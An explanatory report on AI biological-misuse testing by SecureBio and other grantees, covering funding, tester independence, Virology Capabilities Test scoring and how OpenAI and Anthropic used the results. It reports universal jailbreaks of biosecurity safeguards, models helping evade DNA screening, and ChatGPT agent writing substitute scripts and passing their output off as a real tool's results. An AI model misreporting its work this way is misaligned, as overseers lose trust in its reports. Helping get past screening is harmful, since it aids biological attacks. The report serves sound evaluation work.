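# SecureBio and other Open Philanthropy grantees' tests of AI biological misuse risk, and how AI companies used them

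## Who pays for the tests, who runs them and what they are meant to show

Tests of AI biological misuse risk measure whether an AI model could help someone cause large-scale harm with biology, above all by starting an epidemic. AI companies, government institutes and non-profit organisations run these tests, mostly on general-purpose language models and the software agents that companies build from them. SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote some of the best-known tests. Part of its money comes from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

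The danger depends on who is asking the model for help. A novice, someone with little or no laboratory experience in biology, lacks almost everything an attack would need. If a model could guide novices as a patient supervisor would, many more people could attempt an attack. A trained biologist already has the basic skills, so the fear is that a model would supply rare expertise or help make a pathogen more dangerous than the biologist could alone. A model that explains basic technique well might help a novice a great deal and a virologist not at all, so a test designed around one can easily miss the risk from the other.

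The main question is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. The comparison is with the internet because so much of biology is already online, and a model that only repeats a textbook adds little. Measuring uplift directly takes people, time and, ideally, a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) took 153 novices and eight weeks. Most tests measure the model's own answers, which is easier, and uplift has to be inferred from the results.

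The people who write the questions can't ask how to make a weapon, because the answer key would itself be a hazard. Instead, they ask about dual-use work, which is useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm. A raw score on such questions means little on its own. Ben Mueller, SecureBio's executive director, writes in an afterword to Donoughe's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* that human experts score under 15% on World Class Biology, a SecureBio test of very specialised knowledge. A model that scored 30% would therefore have beaten the experts, even though its score looks low. For this reason, testers report an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions, beside the model's score.

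Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. Companies train their models to decline dangerous requests, and if a declined question counts as zero, a low score may mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refused to answer. Testers can remove this ambiguity by using a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals that only the developer can supply. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls such a version "railfree" and tests it without the separate filters that block hazardous queries. This gives testers an idea of what a user could get from the model if the safeguards failed.

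The organisations that commission these tests want different things from them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes outside assessment as a way to confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and bring in missing expertise. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for biosecurity work, which closed in May 2026, set a higher bar by asking for evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action if they trigger". Question-and-answer tests are better evidence that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. A model that cannot troubleshoot a routine experiment probably cannot guide a novice through a hard one, but a pass only removes that reassurance and does not demonstrate danger. Epoch AI's *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk* documents that models soon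 come close to full marks on most of the public multiple-choice tests, so these tests can offer less and less reassurance. The projects Coefficient Giving said it might fund included "rule-in" evaluations, which would test whether models can help experts with novel dangerous pathogens.

### SecureBio and the Open Philanthropy grants

SecureBio (2024) described itself to the US standards agency NIST as a biosecurity research organisation affiliated with Sculpting Evolution, a research group at MIT. It now has two divisions: Detection, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, and the AI team, which tests models. By Mueller's account, the AI work began because AI companies wanted help understanding what their models could do in biology. Seth Donoughe, a research biologist, built the team and led it until 2026, when he handed it to the virologist Jasper Götting and moved to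 RAND, the American policy research institute. The team's first success was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions on troubleshooting practical virology, on which a public model outscored most expert virologists in April 2025. The team tripled its headcount that year, according to *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe's (2026) review of 2025.

Open Philanthropy's grants to SecureBio vary widely in size, and most of the money was given under labels that don't mention AI. One undated grant provided $1,420,937 over three years for research on reducing risks from advanced biotechnology. It is probably the "November 2022 support" mentioned in Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio Pathogen Early Warning Project*. In November 2024, Open Philanthropy gave $4,000,000 over three years, which its *SecureBio — General Support* describes as backing for new technologies and policy proposals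 against catastrophic pandemics. General support is money that an organisation can spend as it sees fit.

Two much smaller grants were specifically for AI tests. One, of $37,000 in March 2025, paid for a new expert baseline on the VCT. The existing baseline came from virologists working alone. According to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, the new study would measure a group of experts working together, which better reflects how laboratories solve problems. The other grant, of $18,550, supported a public online dashboard of models' scores on biology tests. In February 2026, Mueller and Donoughe reported a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving. They did not give the amount, but wrote that the grant would allow longer-term planning and hiring.

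The grants that Open Philanthropy explicitly tied to AI testing come to $55,550. Some of the general support surely reached the AI team as well, but the public record does not show how much. Two other grants were for detecting pathogens. The early warning project received $570,000, and Good Ventures' *SecureBio — Nucleic Acid Observatory* records $3,430,000 in February 2025 for a genetic sequencing programme. (Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Open Philanthropy's main source of money.) Counting every SecureBio grant as AI safety funding would therefore make the total at least $4 million too high.

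Open Philanthropy also funds organisations that approach the problem differently. RAND, which also tests models on biological tasks, received a $14 million gift from Open Philanthropy that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, assigned to biosecurity. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records a further $6 million in August 2024 for RAND's work on technology and security policy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from forecasters with good track records, received two grants from Open Philanthropy in February 2025 worth $10.08 million over three years. Four months earlier it had received $358,850 to define and forecast "tripwire" evaluations, according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Tripwire Capability Evaluations*. A tripwire is a test result that people agree in advance to treat as a signal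 to act. The institute has since asked biosecurity experts how much particular AI capabilities would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic, in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

### Money from companies and governments

Open Philanthropy did not earmark any of these grants for building the VCT. The Frontier Model Forum supported it through its AI Safety Fund, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, and Mueller thanks the Forum for "generous support". The fund started in late 2023 with more than $10 million in total. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Companies whose models are now tested on the VCT therefore helped to pay for it. A later round shared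 more than $5 million among 11 recipients, including SecureBio, this time for agentic tests, in which the model uses software tools to carry out a task of several steps instead of answering a question.

Together with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, the Forum is also funding a large laboratory study in which some novices use AI and others use only the internet. The study's outline matches that of the trial Hong and colleagues ran at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

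SecureBio also earns money from AI companies. Mueller and Donoughe write that it licenses its tests to several leading developers, collects expert baselines for them, checks the quality of the developers' own tests and assesses models before their public release. They describe licensing as the more durable way to get the tests used in real decisions.

Governments became involved later, and SecureBio now has a research contract on biology with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing office. In February 2026 SecureBio announced a three-year project to develop biological threat evaluations for the European Commission's AI Office, which helps to enforce the EU's AI Act (SecureBio 2026). SecureBio will fit existing tests such as the VCT into the Commission's assessment framework, write new ones where coverage is thin, measure expert baselines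 and build software to run the tests consistently. The research group FAR.AI leads the consortium, whose other members are SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI, Nemesys Insights and SecureBio had all received grants in the same round of the AI Safety Fund. There are few competent testers, and the regulator is hiring from the groups that the industry's fund has supported.

Britain's role is less clear. Mueller writes that "all major government AI agencies" work with the AI team, which should include the UK AI Security Institute. But SecureBio called the European work its second major government contract for such evaluations, after the CAISI one, which rules out a British contract of that size before February 2026. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the institute runs its own uplift studies, some of them in a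 laboratory.

### How independent the testers are

SecureBio assesses models whose developers buy its tests, sometimes pay for its assessments and decide how much of a model it may see. In response, it published a set of principles in the week before 5 July 2026, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), more than a year after the VCT. In them, SecureBio says that it asks some companies to cover its costs, takes nothing from others, and discloses which applies in each public report. It also says that it accepts no funding that depends on the results, chooses the methods and controls the write-up. Under the principles, a developer sees the report before publication and can have confidential business information removed, but cannot remove an unfavourable finding.

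Other rules protect the tests themselves. SecureBio has a "holdout" set of tasks that nobody outside the organisation sees, and compares a model's performance on those with its performance on the rest. If a model did much better on the shared tasks, there would be reason to suspect it had been trained on them. Companies are not allowed to train on any part of the tests, and they receive overall scores so that they cannot find and fix individual answers.

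This prevents the crude kinds of influence but does less about the ordinary commercial kind, because a tester can want next year's contract even when this year's fee has no conditions attached. Access is a bigger problem. SecureBio had the unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. A company that disliked a report could offer less time on the next model, or none, and SecureBio can promise only to state publicly when it had too little access to judge.

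SecureBio also helps build some of the safeguards in the models it tests. Mueller and Donoughe write that the team gave several developers lists of dangerous biological topics to filter out of training data. This work is useful and few others could do it, but it means that the team may later evaluate safeguards it helped build, a conflict of interest that the rules on funding do not cover.

The largest single sum comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. SecureBio's *Building a Three Day Early Warning* announced a grant of $17.2 million, more than three times the combined value of the four Open Philanthropy grants for research, general support and AI tests. SecureBio may spend it only on Detection, which has separate leadership and budgets from the AI team, and the grant places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio can publish. Apollo Research, which also evaluates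 AI models, charges market rates and refuses other grants or investments from the organisations it evaluates, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*. The best evidence of SecureBio's independence is a single report, which is too little to establish a pattern. While the OpenAI Foundation was still considering the grant, SecureBio published an assessment of GPT-5.5 which found that the model sometimes announced a refusal and then supplied part of the answer anyway.

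If philanthropic funding biases the findings at all, it biases them towards greater danger. Coefficient Giving believes that engineered pathogens may be among the biggest risks to humanity, and expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026. A grantee that found the danger to be small would weaken the case for its own funding. RAND and the Forecasting Research Institute would normally count as outside checks on SecureBio, but they share its funder, and Donoughe has moved from SecureBio to RAND. Agreement among the three is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. This matters little for scores on questions with fixed answers, which a funder's views can hardly affect, but more for judgements about which questions to ask and how worrying a high score is.

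Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund for assessments, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. It argues that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to fund the work. The money would still come from the industry, but a tester would no longer depend on the company whose model it had just criticised. The AI Safety Fund already does something similar for research, but pre-release assessments are still arranged between one company and one tester.

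## How the Virology Capabilities Test was built and how to read its scores

The VCT has fixed answers, so its scores depend less on who paid for it than on how its developers chose and marked the questions. Most earlier biology tests for AI models asked for exam-style facts, but laboratory work usually goes wrong for reasons other than a missing fact. An experiment gives an ambiguous result, often one that a researcher has to judge by eye before working out what failed and what to try next. Much of the knowledge this takes is tacit, meaning people pick it up from colleagues and seldom write it down. The VCT is an attempt to test such knowledge with questions that have definite answers.

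### Writing the questions

The team came from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety (a research non-profit), MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC, according to Chow, in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. They looked for virologists with at least one year of graduate research, and ended up with people who had almost six years on average. Many joined after talking to the team at a virology conference. By the count in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory experience. (AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) puts the number at 57, perhaps because it leaves out people whose questions did not survive review.)

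Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. It had to test something that a competent virologist needs to know in the lab. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and the team removed the questions that non-experts could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

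The web-search step ties the VCT to uplift because it removes questions that people could answer with the internet alone. The answers to the remaining questions may still be online. SecureBio suspects that models have pieced together much of this knowledge from papers, online forums and patents, where it is too scattered for a person to find in an afternoon.

The questions cover virology methods with dual-use potential and some closely related ones. The team left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that they judged too hazardous to include. The VCT therefore does not directly test the most dangerous knowledge. A high score is a reason to suspect that a model has that knowledge, because a model that can troubleshoot standard methods can probably troubleshoot more dangerous related ones. This inference is reasonable for a model trained on everything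 its developer could collect, but weaker if the developer filtered dangerous topics out of the training data, because the model might keep its VCT score and still know little about those topics.

SecureBio shares the full dataset on request with organisations that have a record of work on biosecurity or AI safety, including AI companies, universities and government agencies, subject to export restrictions. It has good reason to limit access, because the answer key collects expert advice on dual-use methods in one place, and because questions posted openly would soon end up in training data, after which a model could score well from memory. But the limits also mean that few outsiders can check whether the key is right.

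### The result of April 2025

To get an expert baseline, the team asked virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each one questions in those areas. Nobody received a question they had written or reviewed, and everyone could use the internet. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, then the company's leading reasoning model, scored 43.8%.

These two figures are based on different sets of questions, because o3 answered the whole test and each expert answered only part of it. A fairer comparison scores the model and each expert on only the questions that expert answered, and by that measure o3 beat 94% of the experts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% on the whole test and beat 81% of the experts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and beat 75%. The two measures can rank models differently. OpenAI's older o1 scored 35.4% on the whole test, lower than Gemini 2.5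 Pro, but beat 89% of the experts.

Matching questions to each expert's field favours the humans, since they lost no marks for not knowing other fields. The result is therefore more impressive than it looks from the raw scores. SecureBio also tested earlier models and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median expert, though nobody knew this at the time.

Models were improving on other biology tests too. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight sets of questions, ten times each. The best score on the text-only part of the VCT rose more than fourfold, and o3 did twice as well as the expert virologists. Several models also matched or passed experts on other hard tests, including one on planning DNA cloning. Prompting a model to reason step by step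 made little difference, but models with extended reasoning built in usually did better. Justen co-wrote the VCT, so the study is not an independent check on it, but the results on the other tests make it unlikely that the VCT result was a quirk of one set of questions.

The result's implications for danger are more disputable. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote a commentary in AI Frontiers arguing that public models with these skills raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because skills once limited to a few hundred top virologists become available to hundreds of millions of people. This argument equates good advice with skill. SecureBio is more careful, and points out that the VCT covers standard methods used daily in beneficial research and does not measure hazard itself.

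SecureBio also considers the objection that only someone who already knows a lot of virology could ask such detailed questions. It replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck, and that the VCT covers the problems where people get stuck. That may well be true, but the VCT doesn't test it, because the model is given a clear description of the problem and a well-chosen image, and a beginner might supply neither.

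### Why experts score so low

Specialists scored only 22.1% on questions in their own subject, in large part because of how the VCT is marked. Its questions can have several correct answers, and a response gets no credit unless it selects all of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that every question has five statements to judge true or false, and that a person has the same chance of being right about each one, independently of the others. Someone who is right about 74% of statements would get the whole question right about 22% of the time (0.74^5). Someone who is right about 85% would do so about 44% of the time. Those are roughly the actual scores of the experts and o3. In this example, o3 scores twice as high as the experts but is right only 11 percentage points more often on each statement. Tossing a coin for each statement would give a score of about 3%.

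Real mistakes are not independent, because a virologist who misreads the experiment will probably get several statements wrong in the same question. The same number of mistakes then spoils fewer questions, so the true accuracy per statement behind a score of 22.1% is likely to be lower than 74%. Even so, the score does not mean that virologists are wrong about four-fifths of virology. The strict marking has some merit, because a diagnosis that is mostly right can still lead a researcher to repeat the wrong step.

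The other part of the explanation is that each answer is the agreed view of a few virologists, and a single virologist often disagrees with it. SecureBio had expected individuals to do better. Researchers with a failed experiment show their results to several colleagues, each of whom knows a different technique well. SecureBio thinks that a model trained on the writing of the whole field reproduces something like the combined judgement of such a group. If so, outscoring one virologist is much easier than outscoring a laboratory. The small Open Philanthropy grant for a baseline of experts working together was meant to provide that second comparison.

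An answer key based on agreement among experts becomes less reliable as models improve. The team noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Now that models are no longer weaker than the experts, such disagreement may mean that the key is wrong. Justen found that scores on several older tests levelled off well below 100%, and took this as a sign both that models had reached the top and that the tests contained errors. The highest meaningful score on the VCT is probably also below 100%, but nobody has published how far below.

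### Scores since 2025

Models have kept improving. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was higher than the score of every expert who had taken the test. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had outscored them all before. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in June. The newest figure, from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), is about 61% for the model that OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is at about the same level.

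The last column of this table applies the five-statement illustration to each score, and is no more than a rough guide.

| Who answered | Score on the full VCT | Accuracy per statement in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, own specialties | 22.1% | 74% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 43.8% | 85% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about 58% | 90% |
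| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | about 61% | 91% |

Comparing the newest models with the experts is no longer very useful. Once a model has outscored every expert, its percentile cannot rise, so models that have reached that point can be compared only by their raw scores.

Models might also pick the right options from clues in the wording without understanding the problem. SecureBio describes a second version of the test, VCT-v2, as more resistant to shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on that version as well. If its original score had depended heavily on such clues, it should have scored lower on VCT-v2, unless the new version is easier in some other way.

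### Comparing scores from different sources

AI companies often publish a model's virology score next to a human score, but the two are not always comparable. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) reported results on 350 unpublished troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, with an average human baseline of 40%. That set has a different number of questions from the VCT and a baseline almost twice as high. Differences in the questions, the marking or the people who set the baseline could each explain the gap. A score of 40% would match the human baseline on OpenAI's set but would be nearly double the expert average on the VCT. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 18.8% on the VCT, below the expert average, but beat the human baseline on OpenAI's set.

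xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) compares scores from different sets of questions. xAI tested Grok 4 on only the text questions and reported 60% for the version it sells to developers and 71% for the one on its website. It compared both with the experts' 22.1% and called the performance superhuman, but the experts' figure comes from a test in which two-thirds of the questions have images. Grok 4 may well have been better than the experts, as o3 had been on the same text questions in Justen's study, but the size of any lead is unknown. Comparing Grok 4's 60% from August 2025 with GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% on the full test would also wrongly suggest that models had not improved in fifteen months.

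xAI's two figures are 11 points apart for what is nominally the same model. With only about a hundred questions, some of this could be chance. The rest would have to come from the way xAI set up each product, for instance its instructions and tools. Even a single tester's numbers can shift in this way. SecureBio wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol's 68% on World-Class Biology was about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies 59% for the older model, but its own earlier report had given a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 53.2%. A change in the model before release or in the software around it might explain this. SecureBio's public dashboard is a partial remedy, because SecureBio runs every model on it with identical settings.

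Refusals can make a model's score too low or too high. If they count as failures, a model that would get 60% of the questions right but declines half of them will score about 30%. SecureBio therefore also reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which leave out the declined questions, but the questions a model agrees to answer may not be typical. On one of SecureBio's later tests, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, yet its corrected score was higher than GPT-5.5's. SecureBio marks such results with a warning sign. GPT-5.5 refused no questions on the VCT, so refusals did not affect its score of 52.0%. SecureBio cautions that corrected scores, which reflect what a model knows, do not show how much help users get once the safeguards are on.

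Small differences between scores deserve little attention. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5's score a margin of 0.3 points, which seems to reflect how much the result varied when the model took the test repeatedly. OpenAI warns that its own margins don't account for variation between problems. If the 322 questions are a sample of all the questions virologists might have written, a score of 52% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models that answer the same questions share part of this error. Even so, the two-point difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is weak evidence that one would be more useful in a laboratory.

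### The later tests

The VCT scores a single reply to each question. Cai (2025), a member of SecureBio's AI team, names this as the test's main limit in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. SecureBio has since written tests on other parts of biology and tests in which the model has to do the work itself.

Two other tests, neither of them public, follow the VCT's method with text-only questions. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers the general laboratory techniques that the VCT left out. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical work with a few pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially likely to be misused. This test is closer to the real danger than the VCT is, and Claude Opus 4 refused to answer almost all of its questions.

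World-Class Biology has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Models answer in their own words, and graders check each answer against lists of what it must and must not contain. Models therefore can't guess from multiple-choice options, but the score depends on how well the grading lists are written.

The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) has three tasks: designing DNA fragments that fit together, getting a sequence past DNA suppliers' screening, and writing code for a laboratory robot. Every model tested in SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* beat the median human expert on all three. The Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE) covers a longer project, redesigning a protein with specialised biological AI tools, in one planning task and eight practical ones. Mueller and Donoughe write that agents use the tools well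 but apply their knowledge inconsistently from step to step. SecureBio's 2026 assessments add a separate test of evading DNA screening and ReproBAIT, in which an agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the papers about it.

BioTIER measures refusals instead of ability. It consists of 542 prompts in three tiers: the most dangerous topics, risky topics that verified researchers should be able to ask about, and harmless biology, including some topics that border on risky ones. A model gets one score for refusing the first two tiers and another for answering the third, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score but be useless to biologists.

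These scores can change after a model goes on sale. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of hazardous prompts Gemini 3.1 Pro refused rose from 46% to 74%, apparently because Google had added or tightened a filter outside the model. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones. A score from a model's launch may therefore be a poor guide to how often the same product refuses prompts a few months later.

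## How unreleased models are assessed and what companies did with the results

To have an unreleased model assessed by outside testers, a company gives them a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training. The company switches off the filters that would block dangerous questions, and may supply a helpful-only version. The testers run question tests such as the VCT, then agentic tests. Specialists also spend hours in open conversation with the model to test its knowledge and find out what it will help with. The testers write a report, which the company usually summarises in its system card, the safety document it publishes alongside a model.

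The company alone decides what to do about the findings. It may list a score as one input among many, give a result as a reason for a decision, or build the testers' material into a safeguard. These uses are easy to confuse, because a test can appear in a system card without having affected anything. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for such documents and argues that the public needs to know both the results and how they inform decisions. Two of the co-authors worked at SecureBio.

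### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a relative of o3 that can browse the web and run code, in July 2025. Eight members of SecureBio's AI team tested a helpful-only version through the ChatGPT website. They worked by hand, so they used selected questions instead of whole tests, including 15 VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong and 10 that it always got right. The agent did no better than o3, answering the easy questions and failing the hard ones. This is roughly what one would expect, since the VCT's developers had removed the questions that people could answer by searching the web.

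The result was different on World-Class Biology, where SecureBio chose ten questions that depend on a thorough search of the literature and that o3 typically got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the agent had been no better than o3, it would have got four or more right only about one time in twenty. Because SecureBio picked questions that favour a model with web access, the result is weak evidence of how the agent would do on the whole test. But it did show that browsing let the agent answer questions that o3 could not, which is what the testers wanted to know.

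The product also seems to have changed during the assessment. By the time the team ran its tests on human pathogens and molecular biology, the agent had begun to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of searching at length, and it scored lower than o3. Testers who depend on a company's live website can do little about such changes. In another task, the agent failed to install a protein-design tool, wrote its own substitute scripts and presented their output as the real tool's results.

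Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of laboratory work on dangerous human viruses, then questioned the agent for about ten hours. Its research ability worried them most. It gave accurate references to obscure publications, and it could combine background, experimental design and practical help in a single answer. SecureBio concluded that the agent therefore had some new capabilities that would be useful to a malicious user.

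OpenAI treated the agent as High capability, its level for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so. It reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to reaching that level and that several small improvements could together be enough to reach it. This is a sensible way to handle gradual progress, because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might never see a change large enough to act on.

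OpenAI listed SecureBio's assessment as one of seven kinds of biological evidence and did not single it out as the reason for the decision. When OpenAI itself ran a set of SecureBio's virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models. On a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it had the best score of any model but was still below the experts. Some of the clearest evidence that the agent was an improvement on o3 therefore came from SecureBio's assessment, which may have counted for more than its place on OpenAI's list suggests. Seven other specialists, who each spent three to five hours with the agent, thought it could help graduate students and researchers a great deal, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months.

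The High classification brought stricter safeguards. OpenAI trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to withhold detailed instructions on dual-use work. One automated monitor picks out conversations about biology, and a second checks whether an answer is too dangerous to show. In a deliberately difficult test, the second monitor caught about 84% of the material it should have. OpenAI also bans users who persistently seek dangerous information.

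Before launch, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks (ways to bypass a model's safeguards on many different requests), which OpenAI patched. OpenAI also gave people without a biology background two quizzes on dangerous biological agents. With the safeguarded product, their average was about six points higher on one quiz and a point lower on the other, and both differences were within the margin of error. The study was designed to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one. *Risky Business*, an outside review by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised the safeguards but argued that the real test would be how they performed.

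### Later OpenAI models

SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI turned off the external filters, but the checkpoints were still trained to refuse some requests. They refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. Three specialists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience also talked with the model for about 22 hours. In one exchange, they gave it a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. SecureBio found that the model usually withheld practical details but would discuss concepts and research directions. This probably limits its value to novices, but an expert may need only the direction. SecureBio therefore named planning by experts as its main remaining concern.

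OpenAI summarised the results somewhat more favourably in its system card than SecureBio had. SecureBio had said that the model redirected risky requests in a way consistent with earlier OpenAI models such as GPT-5.4. OpenAI said the checkpoints had stronger guardrails than its previous leading model, and left out the finding that refusals sometimes contained part of the answer. It kept SecureBio's warning about experts and the caveat that SecureBio had not systematically tested resistance to jailbreaks. For the same launch, CAISI tested a checkpoint with reduced refusals and saw no broad increase in dangerous biological capabilities over a helpful-only version of the older GPT-5.

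SecureBio had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. The testers had a helpful-only version as well as the launch candidate, so they could measure the model's knowledge separately from its refusals. According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded that the model could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, although the model's judgement was still limited. Across these assessments, SecureBio also found that models could sometimes help evade DNA screening and that users could sometimes weaken the models' refusals.

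SecureBio's concern about experts fits poorly with OpenAI's levels. High covers help for novices with known threats. Critical, the level above, covers models that help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or that complete the whole engineering process without human help. A model that makes an expert better at working with a known pathogen meets neither definition. OpenAI anticipated this case when it planned the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, and designed them to cover it. The gap is therefore mainly in how OpenAI classifies models, and the safeguards may still protect against this kind of help.

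After the limited release, SecureBio ran BioTIER, its test of refusals, on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model answered 99% of the safe prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. SecureBio says the best models refuse more than 90%. A high refusal rate can make a model less useful to legitimate users, as it did with Claude Opus 5.5. BioTIER also does not measure whether a company would notice and ban someone who kept asking such questions for weeks, which is how OpenAI expects a real attacker to behave. Even so, 66% is a weak result for a model that scored so high on SecureBio's knowledge tests.

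None of OpenAI's known next steps looks like a response to it. In July OpenAI doubled its top reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) presents this as part of continuing work on safeguards. A bounty for jailbreaks also does little about dangerous questions that the model answers without a jailbreak. When OpenAI updated the GPT-5.6 family in August, it kept the same safeguards.

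OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, still lists the VCT as one of four tests for the High level. The threshold is 31%, OpenAI's estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% in OpenAI's own run. Every model in the GPT-5.6 family also passed. o3 would have passed in April 2025, but OpenAI did not treat it as High. The VCT is now unlikely to change a classification because leading models score so far above the threshold, and OpenAI's documents only list it as an input.

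GPT-6 Astra passed two of the other three tests. One, on tacit laboratory knowledge, has a threshold of 80%. The model's raw score was 63.3%, but OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get an upper limit on ability, which raises the score to 90%. Leaving out the refused questions, as SecureBio does, would give about 86%, which also passes. More than a year after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI still calls the High classification precautionary and notes that laboratory studies of uplift might change it.

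SecureBio tested a helpful-only checkpoint of GPT-6 Astra and two versions with safeguards. The model achieved record scores on the VCT but scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on World-Class Biology. It was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could generate workable protein designs within the task's limits on time and computing power.

### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which requires stricter safeguards than it had used before. The level is meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's policy, a model needs these safeguards if it reaches that threshold or if the company cannot show that the model is far enough below it, so ambiguous test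 results count in favour of stricter safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) gives the results of four kinds of test that SecureBio made or helped make. The last concerns ASL-4, the next level up, which covers substantial help to state weapons programmes.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above the threshold |
| Two long virology tasks, made with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Under 50% rules out ASL-3 risk; over 80% indicates it | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
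| Evading DNA screening | Complete success for at least one pathogen | Not reached |
| Creative biology | None; a score close to Claude Sonnet 3.7's is weak evidence against ASL-4 risk | 45%, against 41% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 |

The VCT could not have settled whether Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards than Sonnet 4, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 had also beaten the expert average and Anthropic released both under the lower ASL-2 standard. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* cited the VCT to show that the company's models had gone from below the experts to comfortably above them within a year. That improvement supports the general case for caution but does not explain why Anthropic treated Opus 4 differently.

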